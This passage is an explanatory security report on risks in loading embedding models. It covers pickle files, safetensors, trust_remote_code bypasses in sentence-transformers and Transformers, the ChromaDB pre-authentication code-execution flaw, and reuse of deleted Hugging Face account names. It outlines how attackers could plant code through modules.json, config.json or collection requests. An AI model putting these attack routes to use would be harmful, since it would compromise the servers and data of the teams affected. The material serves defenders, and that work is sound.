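PyTorch now claims only that the mode "narrows the surface of remote code execution attacks". A file can still crash or stall the program, and memory corruption may still be possible, according to the documentation.

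People can also switch the mode off. When PyTorch rejects a file, the first option in its error message is to reload it with `weights_only=False`, which "will likely succeed" but can run arbitrary code. The message tells users to do this only if they trust the source. The shortcut is tempting for someone trying five models in a week in a notebook. The documentation also recommends the unrestricted mode for old files that contain a whole model rather than just its weights.

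Some libraries turn off the restriction for their users. Kellas and colleagues found that flair, a text-processing library, does this because its models need functions that are not on PyTorch's list. Other libraries still have old code that loads files without setting the restriction. OSV's *CVE-2026-1839* (April 2026) describes such a call in the code that Transformers, Hugging Face's general model library, uses to load checkpoints during training. PyTorch 2.6 or later should restrict that call by default. A company can also set the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` to make PyTorch apply the restriction even where a library has turned it off.

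### What safetensors guarantees

The restricted mode still carries out a stranger's instructions, though fewer of them. Safetensors, a format Hugging Face released in September 2022, contains no instructions. The file starts with a header that gives each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest is the numbers themselves. Kellas and colleagues call the format secure based on independent audits.

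The guarantee covers only opening that one file. Someone may still have deliberately altered its weights, and the rest of the repository may include Python files or an old pickle file that another program will open.

Converting old models to safetensors is another weak point, because the converter has to open the pickle first. The security start-up HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could take over Hugging Face's conversion service. Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks* quotes HiddenLayer's finding that an attacker could hijack any model submitted for conversion. The attacker could also use the service to propose changes to any repository on the hub. An owner who accepted such a change could have ended up with a valid safetensors file containing the attacker's weights.

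### How much of the hub still uses pickle

Kellas and colleagues counted file formats in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, ten times over about two years. In the last count, in March 2025, 44.9% of 16,661 repositories contained a pickle. The paper gives the share with no other format as 21%, but its own count of 4,553 such repositories works out to 27%. These pickle-only repositories included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models.

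Repositories with only pickles had more than 400 million downloads a month, and those with both pickles and safetensors had 1.7 billion. Both numbers were rising. The larger one overstates the danger, because a library that prefers safetensors never opens the pickle beside it. The researchers identified formats by file extension, which is usually reliable but not proof. The hub has grown a lot since March 2025, and pickle's share may have fallen.

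The researchers checked how often PyTorch's restricted mode would block files in repositories that had only pickles. They were able to analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular, and 219 of these (15.4%) had at least one file that needed a function or class the mode does not allow. Many of these functions came from ordinary libraries such as numpy, which handles numerical work in Python. People downloaded the 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month, and users whose models will not load have a clear reason to turn the restriction off.

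### A separate list for each library

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to remove that reason. PyTorch uses the same list of permitted functions for every model, while PickleBall creates a list for each library from the library's source code. It starts with the class of model the library is supposed to return. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the function the method returns and then examines the types of its arguments. If not, it permits the class itself and examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes. It continues until it has no new classes to examine.

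PickleBall produces a list of what a file may import and a shorter list of what it may call. A replacement for Python's pickle module enforces both lists when someone loads a model. If a file imports something that isn't listed, PickleBall substitutes an empty stand-in and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. The stand-ins allow models to load even when they contain leftovers from training that aren't needed to run them, such as the training program's settings, as models often do.

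The test set had 84 malicious files and 252 harmless models from 16 libraries. Scanners had found 82 of the malicious files on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two to evade scanners. PickleBall blocked all 84 and correctly loaded 201 of the harmless models, or 79.8%. PyTorch's restricted mode also blocked all 84 but loaded only 157, or 62.3%. Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 involved two image-recognition libraries, and some of those libraries' files use different names for the same code.

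PickleBall's perfect blocking rate was measured against attackers who were not trying to beat it. Their files called functions that no model in the test needed, and the researchers acknowledge that someone might build an attack out of permitted functions, though they knew of no such attack. They also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand, including sentence-transformers, before PickleBall could analyse them properly. The median slowdown in loading was only 1.75%, but they measured it against a slower version of pickle than the one Python normally uses.

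A team that uses embedding models would gain little from switching to PickleBall. In the test, PickleBall and PyTorch's restricted mode both loaded all 76 sentence-transformers models, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and all 14 models from FlagEmbedding, another embedding library. A failure to load an embedding model of this kind in restricted mode would be unusual, so the team should find out which function the file would have called before trying again with the restriction off.

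## Models that bring their own Python code: the sentence-transformers flaw of 2026

A team that accepts only safetensors files can still run a stranger's code, because some model repositories include Python files that the model needs to work. The sentence-transformers library is supposed to run such files only if the user has turned on the trust_remote_code setting. Before version 6.0, which Hugging Face announced in August 2026, the library skipped that check for any model in a folder on the local disk. Security teams often recommend keeping an internal copy of outside models, and loading such a copy from a local folder bypassed the check.

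### Why some models need their own code

For common architectures such as BERT, the Transformers library, which sentence-transformers uses, already contains the calculation that turns a text into a vector. Neither the weights file nor config.json contains this calculation, so researchers who invent a new one have to publish code for it. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues point out in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) that every user would otherwise have to rebuild the architecture by hand.

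The English embedding model nomic-embed-text-v1, from February 2024, is a typical case. It resembles BERT but differs most notably in its rotary position embeddings, which mark a word piece's place in the text by rotating vectors through an angle that depends on the position. Transformers had no class for the exact architecture that the model's developer, Nomic, had built. Users had good reason to accept the extra code because the model could read 8,192 word pieces at once and beat two of OpenAI's embedding models on a standard benchmark. Transformers got its own version of the architecture on 1 April 2026, according to Hugging Face's *NomicBERT*, almost 26 months after the model's release. On the card of the later nomic-embed-text-v1.5, Nomic says that its text models no longer need the setting from Transformers 5.5.0 and sentence-transformers 5.3.0 onwards.

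Sometimes the new part is only a small step at the end. Sentence Transformers' *Creating Custom Models* includes an example of a custom pooling module, the stage that combines the vectors of the word pieces into one. The module averages the vectors, then multiplies the first number in the result by 0.99⁰, the second by 0.99¹, and so on. A configuration file can supply the 0.99 but not the formula, so the formula comes in a Python file, decay_pooling.py.

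Other models need code to manage adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that tune one model for different tasks. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, Jina Embeddings v3 has five adapters, including one for search queries and one for classification. The original version relied on trust_remote_code=True, but Jina AI's newer *jina-embeddings-v3-hf* works without it.

Newer Jina AI models still use trust_remote_code=True. It appears in the loading code on the model cards for *jina-embeddings-v4* and, for people who load the model through Transformers, *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small*. The examples in *Multi-Vector (Late Interaction) Embedding Models with Sentence Transformers* (2026), Hugging Face's announcement of sentence-transformers 6.0, use the setting for LFM2.5-ColBERT-350M and pplx-embed-v1-late-0.6b, but not for a small model in Jina's v5 family. New models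 seem to need custom code most, and only until the library's maintainers add support for their architecture. Scripts tend to stay in use after that, and those that still contain the setting continue to allow custom code to run, even though the model may no longer need it.

### What the setting permits

All three class names in the modules.json of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 begin with `sentence_transformers.`, which marks them as the library's own code. In the pooling example, one entry is `decay_pooling.DecayMeanPooling`, a class in the repository's decay_pooling.py. With trust_remote_code=True, the library downloads and imports that file.

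Python runs every top-level statement in a file when it imports the file. A malicious line above the class would therefore run before the model embedded any tickets. It would have the same permissions as the rest of the script, which for the ticket team include reading the database passwords. Transformers scans a custom module before running it, but only to check that the packages it imports are installed.

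The code can be in a different repository from the model. If an entry in modules.json begins with another repository's name, the library fetches the class from there. This lets an author maintain one copy for several models. Alibaba, for example, keeps the code for some of its embedding models in the repository Alibaba-NLP/new-impl. A team that has checked who owns the model may therefore be running code that a different account can change.

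The trust_remote_code setting is off by default. Sentence Transformers' *SentenceTransformer* advises users to turn it on only for repositories they trust "and in which you have read the code". Other software may turn it on for them, though. According to LanceDB's *sentence transformers*, the vector database's integration with the library sets it to True by default, although the integration's default model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, doesn't need it. Llama Stack, a framework for building AI applications, leaves it off "for security", according to Llama Stack's *inline::sentence-transformers*.

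### Custom code on five model hubs

Siddiq and colleagues conducted the first large study of such code, covering every repository on five hubs. On Hugging Face, 1.74% of repositories (36,697 of 2,107,935) had custom code, compared with 3.20% on OpenCSG (6,165 of 192,556) and 4.65% on ModelScope (3,193 of 68,736). All 16 repositories on OpenMMLab and all 26 on PyTorch Hub had it.

These counts are approximate. The researchers included a repository if it had the tag `custom_code` or contained a file whose name suggested custom code, such as `hubconf.py` or anything beginning with `modeling_`. A repository with such a file would count even if the file was left over and never run. The pooling example would count only if it had the tag, because `decay_pooling.py` matches none of the names.

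About 13% of Hugging Face's custom-code repositories, or roughly 4,800, had the feature-extraction tag, which many embedding models carry. Another 64.4% were for text generation. The 13% is a share of custom-code repositories, so it does not mean that 13% of embedding models need custom code. Users created a few dozen custom-code repositories a month in late 2022 and 4,898 in April 2025.

Repositories often contain scripts that aren't used when the model loads, such as old training programs. To exclude them, the researchers started from the files that the loading library opens and traced which functions call which others. This left 67,009 of 128,487 Python files. They then ran four analysis tools on the code. Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL search source code for insecure patterns, while YARA searches for signatures of known malware.

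| Tool | Hugging Face repositories flagged | Most frequent finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.70%) | An `assert` statement (78% of findings) |
| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.60%) | NumPy used inside PyTorch code (42%) |
| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.16%) | A comparison whose timing might reveal a secret (98%) |
| YARA | 2,562 (6.98%) | The signature of a 3D-drawing file format (83%) |

### Smells, flaws and malicious code

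Most of these findings are code smells, patterns that often accompany mistakes. A smell becomes an exploitable flaw only if an attacker can reach it and gain something. For example, an `assert` statement stops a program when a condition is false. It is a poor security check because Python can be set to skip it, but in a model's code it usually checks something like whether two blocks of numbers have matching sizes.

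Some of the more alarming results are probably false positives. Bandit reported 10,097 hard-coded passwords on Hugging Face, but its test also flags variables with "token" in their names. In most software a token is a kind of password, but in language and embedding models it is a word piece, so tokenizer code is full of names like `pad_token`. The 34,132 timing warnings from CodeQL may have a similar cause. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier work that put Bandit's precision at 90.79%, but that figure comes from other kinds of Python code and may not apply here.

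A smaller group of findings deserves more attention. Semgrep found 1,557 uses of pickle in PyTorch code and 494 uses of `eval`, which runs text as Python code. Bandit found 3,803 places where a model's code downloads something else from Hugging Face without specifying a fixed version, so whoever controls that other repository can change what the model loads. Even this code is exploitable only if an attacker controls the file, text or repository involved, and static analysis alone cannot establish that.

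An attacker who writes the custom code does not need a flaw in it. Three lines that read a password and send it to a server could pass every check for bad coding habits. Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL therefore mostly measure how careful honest authors are. YARA was the only one of the four tools designed to detect malicious code, and apart from the drawing format it mainly matched code or data associated with detecting virtual machines. Malware detects virtual machines to avoid analysts, but plenty of ordinary software detects them too. The researchers did not consider these matches clear evidence of malware, although they call them "malicious code" in their conclusion.

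Siddiq and colleagues also tried four malware scanners for models or files: ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit. Hugging Face runs ClamAV and PickleScan on every upload. None of the four reported anything in the code that runs when a model loads. These scanners mostly examine saved weights, so a clean result is little evidence that a repository's Python files are safe.

In October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs known to scan uploads automatically. No hub ran custom code in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer. OpenMMLab's maintainers review every contribution to its 16 repositories themselves, which would not be feasible for two million. Hugging Face shows a banner about trust_remote_code, but the researchers found no warning beside the loading code that people copy from model cards.

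### What developers think they are agreeing to

The same researchers read 612 discussions about the setting and its PyTorch Hub equivalent, trust_repo. Most were issues and proposed code changes on GitHub, and the rest came from Hugging Face, Stack Overflow and GitHub's discussion pages. Two of them independently chose the relevant discussions, and a senior colleague settled their differences. The two agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect).

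Many users wrongly assumed that the setting only let the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with pinning and thought that choosing a fixed version also gave permission to run code, or that giving permission also fixed the version. Some understood that code would run but could not tell which files would run, or whether anything isolated them from the rest of the computer.

Many other posts were about getting a model to work. A library would accept the setting in one function but not pass it to the next, or a cloud service would block outside code. People who wanted to avoid the setting copied repositories and edited the files, or modified the library. Others asked the maintainers to add the model's code to the official library, as Transformers later did for Nomic's models. The researchers kept GitHub issues only if the setting's name was in the title, and people tend to open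 issues when something breaks. The sample therefore probably exaggerates technical trouble and underrepresents people who turned the setting on without thinking about it.

In *Disable trust_remote_code*, a discussion of one of Alibaba's embedding models, a user wanted to run the model on a company network that could not connect to Hugging Face. Such networks are one of the main reasons for keeping models on a local disk.

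### The faulty check in sentence-transformers

On 31 July 2026 the US government's National Vulnerability Database published *CVE-2026-68770 Detail*. Bofei Chen had found that sentence-transformers could run a model's Python files even when the user had set `trust_remote_code=False`. The fault was in `import_module_class`, the function that turns a name from `modules.json` into a Python class.

If the name began with `sentence_transformers.`, the function imported the library's own class. For any other name, it had to decide whether to load a Python file supplied with the model, and it did so if this condition was true:

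```python
trust_remote_code or os.path.exists(model_name_or_path)
```

The function loaded the file if either the user had given permission or the model's path existed on the computer. When the user named a model by its hub address, the path normally did not exist, so the file loaded only with the user's permission. When the model was in a local folder, the path always existed, so the file loaded even if the user had set permission to False.

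The developers may have added the condition so that data scientists wouldn't get a security warning about their own files, such as a model they had trained with a custom pooling step and saved to disk. The setting's documentation mentions only code "on the Hub", so a careful reader might have guessed that local models were exempt. But a folder's location on the company's disk doesn't show who wrote the files in it.

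Suppose the ticket team keeps all-MiniLM-L6-v2 in a shared folder. An attacker who can write to that folder but cannot access the ticket database adds a file named modeling_tickets.py and points one entry in modules.json to it. The next time the embedding script starts, the new file runs with the script's database password. If its class also does the work of the stage it replaced, the search results stay the same. The attacker never changes the weights, so checking that they are in safetensors format would not reveal the change.

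An attacker doesn't need access to the company's computers if a team there copies the model onto them. A team that wanted to try a stranger's model might download the whole repository to an internal server and load it from there with trust_remote_code=False. The library ran the Python files in such a copy despite that setting, though it would not have run them if the team had loaded the same model by its hub address.

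An internal copy still helps, because nobody outside can change it after the download. An exact copy of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was also harmless under this flaw, because its modules.json names only the library's own classes. The danger came from treating an internal copy as safe without reading its modules.json or controlling who could edit the folder.

A team can also load a local folder by accident. If the directory where a notebook runs contains a folder named all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the library loads that folder instead of the real model on the hub. Under the faulty condition, any code that came with the folder would run too.

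### Which version fixes it

The published advice on the fix was contradictory. VulnCheck, the security company that registered the flaw, published *sentence-transformers Arbitrary Code Execution on Local Model Load Despite trust_remote_code=False*, which lists versions up to 5.5.1 as affected and names one code change as the fix. This suggests that 5.6.0 was safe, but Red Hat's *CVE-2026-68770* says that 5.6.0 only adds a warning and that the real fix would come in 6.0.

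The library's documentation supports Red Hat's account. According to Sentence Transformers' *misc*, version 6.0 is the first to require trust_remote_code=True for any class from outside the library, whether the model is local or on the hub. Earlier versions could warn about an untrusted class and import it anyway. Hugging Face announced version 6.0 on 18 August, 18 days after the flaw became public.

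Automated tools might also have missed the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-68770* (2026) gives 5.5.1 as the last affected version, but its list of individual versions stops at 2.2.2. A tool that only compared a project's version with that list would not flag any release from 3.0 on.

Updating to version 6.0 may force some teams to update other software too, because it works only with Transformers 5. Red Hat found no practical way to mitigate the flaw without an update. A team that can't update yet can at least check that every class name in modules.json begins with `sentence_transformers.`, which would expose the attack in the advisory, provided that nobody can change the folder afterwards.

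The new rule also makes work harder for teams that write custom modules. They now have to turn on trust_remote_code for their own model, and the setting applies to everything else in the model's folder.

### A dispute over severity

VulnCheck scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or 9.8 under an older version of the scoring system, and called it critical. Red Hat gave it 7.4 under the older version and rated it "Important", one level lower. NVD had not given its own score when it published the entry. Neither VulnCheck nor Red Hat mentions an actual attack.

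Red Hat and VulnCheck disagree about how an attacker would get the model onto the victim's disk. In its score, Red Hat assumes that the attacker must first gain local access. VulnCheck assumes that the attacker can do it easily over a network, without any action by a user.

Red Hat's assumption fits the shared folder but not a team that copies a malicious repository from a public hub, because there the attacker needs only a free account. VulnCheck's score seems too high, because somebody has to choose the malicious model and load it, or at least set up a program that does. TuxCare's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) records a score of 8.0 for a similar flaw in Transformers, and that score does count this step as user action. A score near 8.0 would suit this flaw too, at least for companies that routinely copy models from strangers.

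### Two flaws in Transformers

Transformers had two flaws of its own in 2026 that bypassed the same setting, and neither required a local copy. The security firm Pluto Security disclosed one of them, CVE-2026-4372, on 4 June. Transformers can fetch optimised code from the hub to calculate attention, the part of a network that relates the pieces of a text to one another. VPNCentral's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE Flaw Can Run Code Through Malicious Model Configs* explains that an attacker could put the name of their own repository in an internal field of config.json. When someone loaded the model, a vulnerable version of Transformers fetched the code from that repository and imported it, even with trust_remote_code=False.

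CVE-2026-5241 was more direct. It affected version 5.2.0 and concerned LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. LightGlue relies on a second model, which Transformers also has to load. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-5241* reports that the library read trust_remote_code from the model's own config.json and applied that value to the inner model. If the attacker's file contained True, the inner model's code ran even when the user had set False. The maintainers then removed support for remote code from LightGlue, according to the list of changes on DepScope.

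Transformers reads config.json to decide which architecture to build. An attacker could probably have reached the faulty code by labelling a supposed embedding model as LightGlue in that file, even though a team looking for an embedding model would be unlikely to choose LightGlue itself.

In all three cases the user had refused outside code, but a small text file in the model's folder caused the library to run it anyway. That file was modules.json for CVE-2026-68770 and config.json for the two Transformers flaws. Security reviewers might well skip such files because they contain no program, but the library uses names in them to load code. Each feature that does this needs its own check of the user's choice. The developers had put a check on the usual route, but on a less common one they either left it out or let the file override it.

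The sentence-transformers maintainers had already closed another such route in version 5.4.1. The Dense layer stored the name of a mathematical function in its configuration, and the library imported whatever Python object had that name. NewReleases' *pypi sentence-transformers 5.4.1* warns that a malicious config.json on the hub could have triggered arbitrary imports. The library now accepts only names that begin with `torch.`, unless the user turns on trust_remote_code.

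Updating sentence-transformers alone does not close all of these routes. Version 6.0 requires Transformers 5 but accepts 5.2.0, the release with the LightGlue flaw. It also accepts PyTorch 2.2, whose restricted mode for pickles still has both known flaws.

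## A vector database that loaded any model it was asked for: ChromaDB in 2026

In the sentence-transformers and Transformers flaws, the victim still chose which model to load, but ChromaDB, an open-source vector database, let anyone who could connect to its Python server name a model and turn on trust_remote_code. The server downloaded the model and ran its code before checking whether the sender of the request had permission to use the database. The security company HiddenLayer published this flaw, CVE-2026-45829, on 18 May 2026 and named it ChromaToast. In early November there was still no sign of a fixed version.

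### Why a vector database loads models

The ticket team embeds its tickets and its customers' questions in its own script, but ChromaDB can also do this for its users. According to its description on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, it uses Sentence Transformers by default and also works with models from OpenAI and Cohere. If the user picks Sentence Transformers without naming a model, ChromaDB loads all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

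ChromaDB groups documents into collections. Each collection can have its own embedding function, which specifies a model and the options for loading it (CSO Online, *Unpatched ChromaDB flaw leaves servers open to remote code execution*, 2026). Users want this choice because one model may do better on technical documents and another on text in several languages.

Storing the choice of model in the database also helps, because everyone who searches a collection has to use the model that embedded it. In 2024, Chroma's *Usage Guide* told users who had supplied an embedding function to supply it again whenever they opened the collection, which is easy to forget. In newer versions, a program can send the function's settings when it creates a collection, and the server builds the function from them.

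### Two faults in one request

*ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026), HiddenLayer's report on the flaw, describes two faults. First, the server accepted any model name and almost any loading option. It checked only that each option's value was a simple type, such as text, a number, or true or false, so it allowed trust_remote_code to be set to true. Three of ChromaDB's embedding functions then passed the options directly to the code that loads the model.

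The second fault is that, when a request to create a collection arrived, the server built the embedding function five lines of code before it checked the sender's credentials. Lammerts (2026), in *CVE-2026-45829*, an analysis for the security company Hadrian, suggests that the design treated building the function as a routine part of reading the request. Many programs read a request before deciding whether to allow it, usually without harm, but here reading the settings meant loading a model.

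To attack a server, someone first publishes a model repository containing a malicious Python file. They then ask the server to create a collection, naming that repository as the embedding model and turning on trust_remote_code, without giving a password. The server downloads the repository and imports the Python file, which runs with all the server's permissions. The server then checks the credentials and refuses the request. The vulnerable code always runs these steps in this order, so the attack works every time, though CSO Online calls the flaw a race condition, a term for faults that depend on chance timing.

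Lammerts tested this on 19 May with a server that required a secret token. The server refused an ordinary request without the token. Lammerts then sent another request without it, naming a model in a local folder whose Python file wrote details about the running program to disk. The server returned an error because the folder contained no weights, but it had already run the Python file inside its process. In this test the server never reached the credentials check, and an administrator reading the log would have seen a failed request.

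An attacker who succeeded could read everything the server could, including its stored documents and any passwords in its environment variables. If the ticket team kept its vectors in ChromaDB, the attacker could also read the text of the tickets.

### Which servers were exposed

Chroma, the company behind ChromaDB, rewrote much of the software in the programming language Rust for version 1.0. ChromaDB has since had two servers, a Rust one and an older Python one, and only the Python server has the flaw. The command `chroma run` and the official Docker images (ready-made packages of a program and everything it needs) start the Rust server.

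| How a team runs ChromaDB | Exposure to CVE-2026-45829 |
|---|---|
| Python server, version 1.0.0 or later, with sentence-transformers and Transformers installed | Exposed to anyone who can connect to it |
| The same server without those two libraries | The attack Lammerts tested would not work |
| Rust server | Not exposed |
| Inside a script or notebook, with no server open to the network | Not exposed |

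The two model libraries are optional, though Lammerts believes most teams running their own server have them. Blocking the current web interface for creating collections would not protect a company, because the older interface had the same fault and nobody can switch it off.

Some servers did not check credentials at all. The setup instructions in the Chroma Cookbook show that operators configure authentication themselves. On a server where nobody has done so, any visitor can create a collection, so moving the credentials check ahead of the model loading would not help.

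HiddenLayer also searched for ChromaDB on Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. Of the instances it found, 73% ran version 1.0.0 or later, the affected range. The share open to attack is probably lower, because the official Docker images have used the safe Rust server since version 1.0.0. The figure also doesn't measure break-ins or include companies that run ChromaDB only on an internal network. News reports read too much into the 73% figure. SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover*, for example, reported that roughly 73% of internet-accessible deployments were affected.

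### The related flaw for logged-in users

HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication RCE via update_collection* (2026), published on 12 June, describes a second flaw, CVE-2026-45833. Users can change a collection's embedding function after creating the collection. The server correctly checks credentials before handling these requests, but anyone with permission to update a collection can name a malicious model and turn on trust_remote_code, and the server will load the model as it does in the first flaw.

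HiddenLayer lists every version from 0.4.17 onwards as affected. That range may start too early, because its report on the first flaw dates the vulnerable feature to version 1.0.0 and both flaws use the same loading code.

HiddenLayer scored the second flaw 9.4 out of 10. Red Hat gave it 7.5 under an older version of the scoring system, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-45833* (2026), the official catalogue entry. Red Hat rated the attack as complex, which is hard to reconcile with HiddenLayer's example of a single request. Red Hat also advises operators to disable the trust_remote_code setting in ChromaDB. In HiddenLayer's account, though, the attacker supplies that setting in the request, so operators seem to have nothing to disable.

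Lammerts describes another variant that attacks the database's users. An attacker who can edit a collection saves malicious settings in it. When a colleague's program later uses that collection to embed data, ChromaDB's client library builds the embedding function from the saved settings and runs the attacker's code on the colleague's computer. Switching to the Rust server might not prevent this, because the fault is in the client library.

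Moving the credentials check would fix neither of these. Tonglet and Lammerts both recommend that the server also discard dangerous loading options, including trust_remote_code. Their proposals would still let users name any model. A logged-in attacker could choose one with a malicious pickle, which would run if the server had old enough versions of sentence-transformers and PyTorch. Limiting users to a short list of approved models would be safer.

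### Reports without a reply and a flaw without a patch

HiddenLayer first wrote to Chroma on 17 February 2026, using the contact details on the company's security page. It tried other Chroma email addresses on 24 February and went through IT-ISAC, a group through which technology companies share threat information, on 5 March. On 16 April it tried all these channels again, along with social media. It published its report a month later and gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0, which appears in NVD's *CVE-2026-45829 Detail* (2026). Chroma had still not responded by 12 June.

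Chroma may have known about the problem for longer. Azraelxuemo, an independent researcher, told SecurityWeek that they had reported it in November 2025 and received no response. Lammerts dates a report to 28 November but credits it to HiddenLayer, and adds that Chroma acknowledged it on 16 December and then ignored more than ten follow-ups. HiddenLayer's own timeline begins in February, so Lammerts has probably confused the two reports. If Chroma did acknowledge a report in December, it had five months' warning before HiddenLayer published. Adlam, in *ChromaDB CVE-2026-45829 Allows Pre-Auth Server Takeover*, notes that an issue on the project's public GitHub page had also described related attacks on the server and the client before HiddenLayer's report came out.

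Chroma released version 1.5.9 on 5 May, according to pepy.tech's *chromadb*. Two weeks later Toulas (2026), in *Max-severity flaw in ChromaDB for AI apps allows server hijacking*, could not establish whether it fixed the flaw, and Chroma had not answered his questions. The attack worked in Lammerts's test of version 1.5.9, so that release had not fixed the flaw.

Neither flaw seems to have been fixed. Version 1.5.9 was still the latest in mid-July, according to PyPI Stats' *chromadb*. In September, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3814* (2026) listed it as affected by the second flaw and named no fixed version. HOL, which sells security tools for AI agents and tracks published flaws, found no reported fix for the first flaw when it last checked its sources on 5 November. Such databases can miss an unannounced fix, but none of them mentions a later release. Version 1.5.9 made up 61% of downloads in a recent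 quarter, according to Pepy.tech. Most people who install ChromaDB therefore get a version with both flaws, although the server flaws matter only to those who run the Python server.

It is unclear whether criminals have used either flaw. The security company Positive Technologies states in *PT-2026-41683 · Chromadb · Chromadb* (2026) that attackers were actively exploiting the first one, but it gives no source. The entry also mentions more than 4,500 instances, but these are servers found through a search engine similar to Shodan, not confirmed victims. HOL's sources did not mark the flaw as exploited. Attacks would have been easy to attempt, since Vulners' *GHSA-F4J7-R4Q5-QW2C ChromaDB Python project has a pre-authentication code injection vulnerability* (2026) lists working attack code on GitHub from 20 May, two days after HiddenLayer's report. They would also have been easy to miss, because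 the request itself looks like an ordinary failure. Lammerts therefore advises operators to look for unexpected connections from the server to Hugging Face and for unfamiliar folders of model code in the server's cache.

### What a list of databases leaves out

A security team's inventory of databases typically records each one's version, owner, data and account holders. An entry for ChromaDB would not show that the server can download models and run their code, and neither would a review of the company's own models. Even if the ticket team embedded every ticket in its own script, using a model the security team had approved, and sent ChromaDB only the finished vectors, a Python server with the model libraries installed would still have loaded a different model at a stranger's request.

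A list of installed packages helps only a little in assessing the danger. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832*, an entry on another ChromaDB flaw, explains that the company's AI products include a vulnerable copy of ChromaDB but do not run its Python server by default. One of them uses it only as a library. OSV also lists packages of Open WebUI, a chat interface for language models, as affected by the first flaw, though Open WebUI's users may never have chosen ChromaDB. A package scanner would flag these products whether or not anyone could attack them. Someone still has to find out which server is running and whether it can load models, and that person may well be on the data science team.

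None of the published accounts describes a security team that overlooked ChromaDB for this reason. The case shows how such an oversight could happen, but not how often it does.

Much of the case is also ordinary security. Checking credentials too late, which can happen in any web server, and leaving a database open to the internet are both old mistakes. A security team that knew nothing about embedding models could have blocked outside attackers by restricting who could connect to the server. Adlam likewise warns against treating the flaw as "a generic AI bug" and tells teams to look for exposed servers first.

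Three other faults in ChromaDB's access controls involved no models, and an experienced database administrator would have recognised them. OSV's *CVE-2026-45830* (2026) describes one that let any logged-in user read or change the data of every tenant (a customer or department that shares the server). HiddenLayer's *RBAC Authorization Bypass* (2026) explains another, in which the server checked whether a user could read or write data but not whose data it was. HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026) covers a third, in which the older web interface left out the tenant's name when checking whether to allow a request.

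CVE-2026-45833 is better evidence that the models themselves matter, because the attack succeeds even when the credentials check works. Conventional databases can run programs too. PostgreSQL, for instance, lets its most privileged accounts start programs on the server, but administrators know to restrict those accounts. In ChromaDB, the UPDATE_COLLECTION permission gave the same power, and an administrator might grant it to anyone who maintains a collection.

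## Models trusted by name: impersonation, re-registered accounts, pinning and signatures

A flaw in ChromaDB let a stranger choose which model a server would load. An attacker who controls a name the victim already trusts can get much the same result without any flaw in the victim's software. The ticket team's script specifies only an account name and a model name, and at each download the hub sends whatever it currently holds under those names. Two researchers showed in 2025 that outsiders could take over genuine names after their owners had given them up. In 2026 several attackers published fakes under plausible names and waited for people to pick them.

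### How a deleted account name comes back into use

Hugging Face lets only one account hold a name at a time, so nobody can open a second account called sentence-transformers while the first exists. But when an owner deleted an account, its name became available again, as Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse*, written for Unit 42, the threat-research group at Palo Alto Networks. Anyone could then register the name, create a model with the same name as the old one and upload whatever they liked.

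An invented organisation, DentalAI, illustrates the attack. Its model, toothfAIry, finds cavities in dental images. In the simpler case, DentalAI deletes its account, and every program that tries to download the model gets a "not found" error. Some developers will notice and switch to another model. If an attacker then registers the name again and uploads a model under it, the other developers' programs will download that model, and to those developers it may look as if an outage has ended.

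The other case is harder to notice. A company called Dentalligence buys DentalAI and transfers DentalAI's model, toothfAIry, to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working without edits. Then an administrator deletes the empty DentalAI account. If an attacker registers that account name and publishes a new toothfAIry there, Hugging Face stops redirecting and sends the attacker's files. The programs never fail, so their owners get no hint that the model has changed.

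A team can check its own code for this problem by requesting each model name from Hugging Face. If the request redirects to another account and the old account no longer exists, anyone can register the old account's name. The check works only before a takeover, because afterwards the old account exists again and the redirect is gone.

### Cloud catalogues that passed the names on

Some companies offer Hugging Face models through their own catalogues, so a customer may never visit Hugging Face itself. Google does this in Vertex AI, its cloud service for building and running models. Saraf and Balassiano compared the Vertex AI catalogue with the accounts on Hugging Face and found several models whose owners had deleted their accounts. Vertex AI still listed these models as verified, which meant only that Google had checked that they could run on its service.

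The researchers registered one of the account names, recreated the model and added a reverse shell. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they could run commands in the container that hosted it. That container was used only to host the model and had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, the same method gave them the permissions of the endpoint (the service that answers requests to the model), and therefore initial access to a customer's Azure environment. Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, also listed models with names that anyone could claim.

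Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of GitHub projects, some well known, that referred to models under such names. Some of the names were default values for a program's options, which a search limited to loading calls would miss. The count measures exposure rather than attacks, since a project may mention a model that few of its users ever load. Saraf and Balassiano removed the malicious code from their models after the tests and describe no criminal use of the method.

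Saraf and Balassiano had reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google began scanning daily for orphaned models, whose owners no longer exist on the hub. The scan marks such a model "verification unsuccessful", and customers can no longer deploy it through Vertex AI. An attacker who registered the owner's name within a day of its deletion might still avoid detection. Saraf and Balassiano also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face but describe no change at either company, and in September 2025 they wrote that the risk still existed. Hugging Face could remove most of the risk by never reissuing a name that other people's code still uses.

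### Fakes under plausible names

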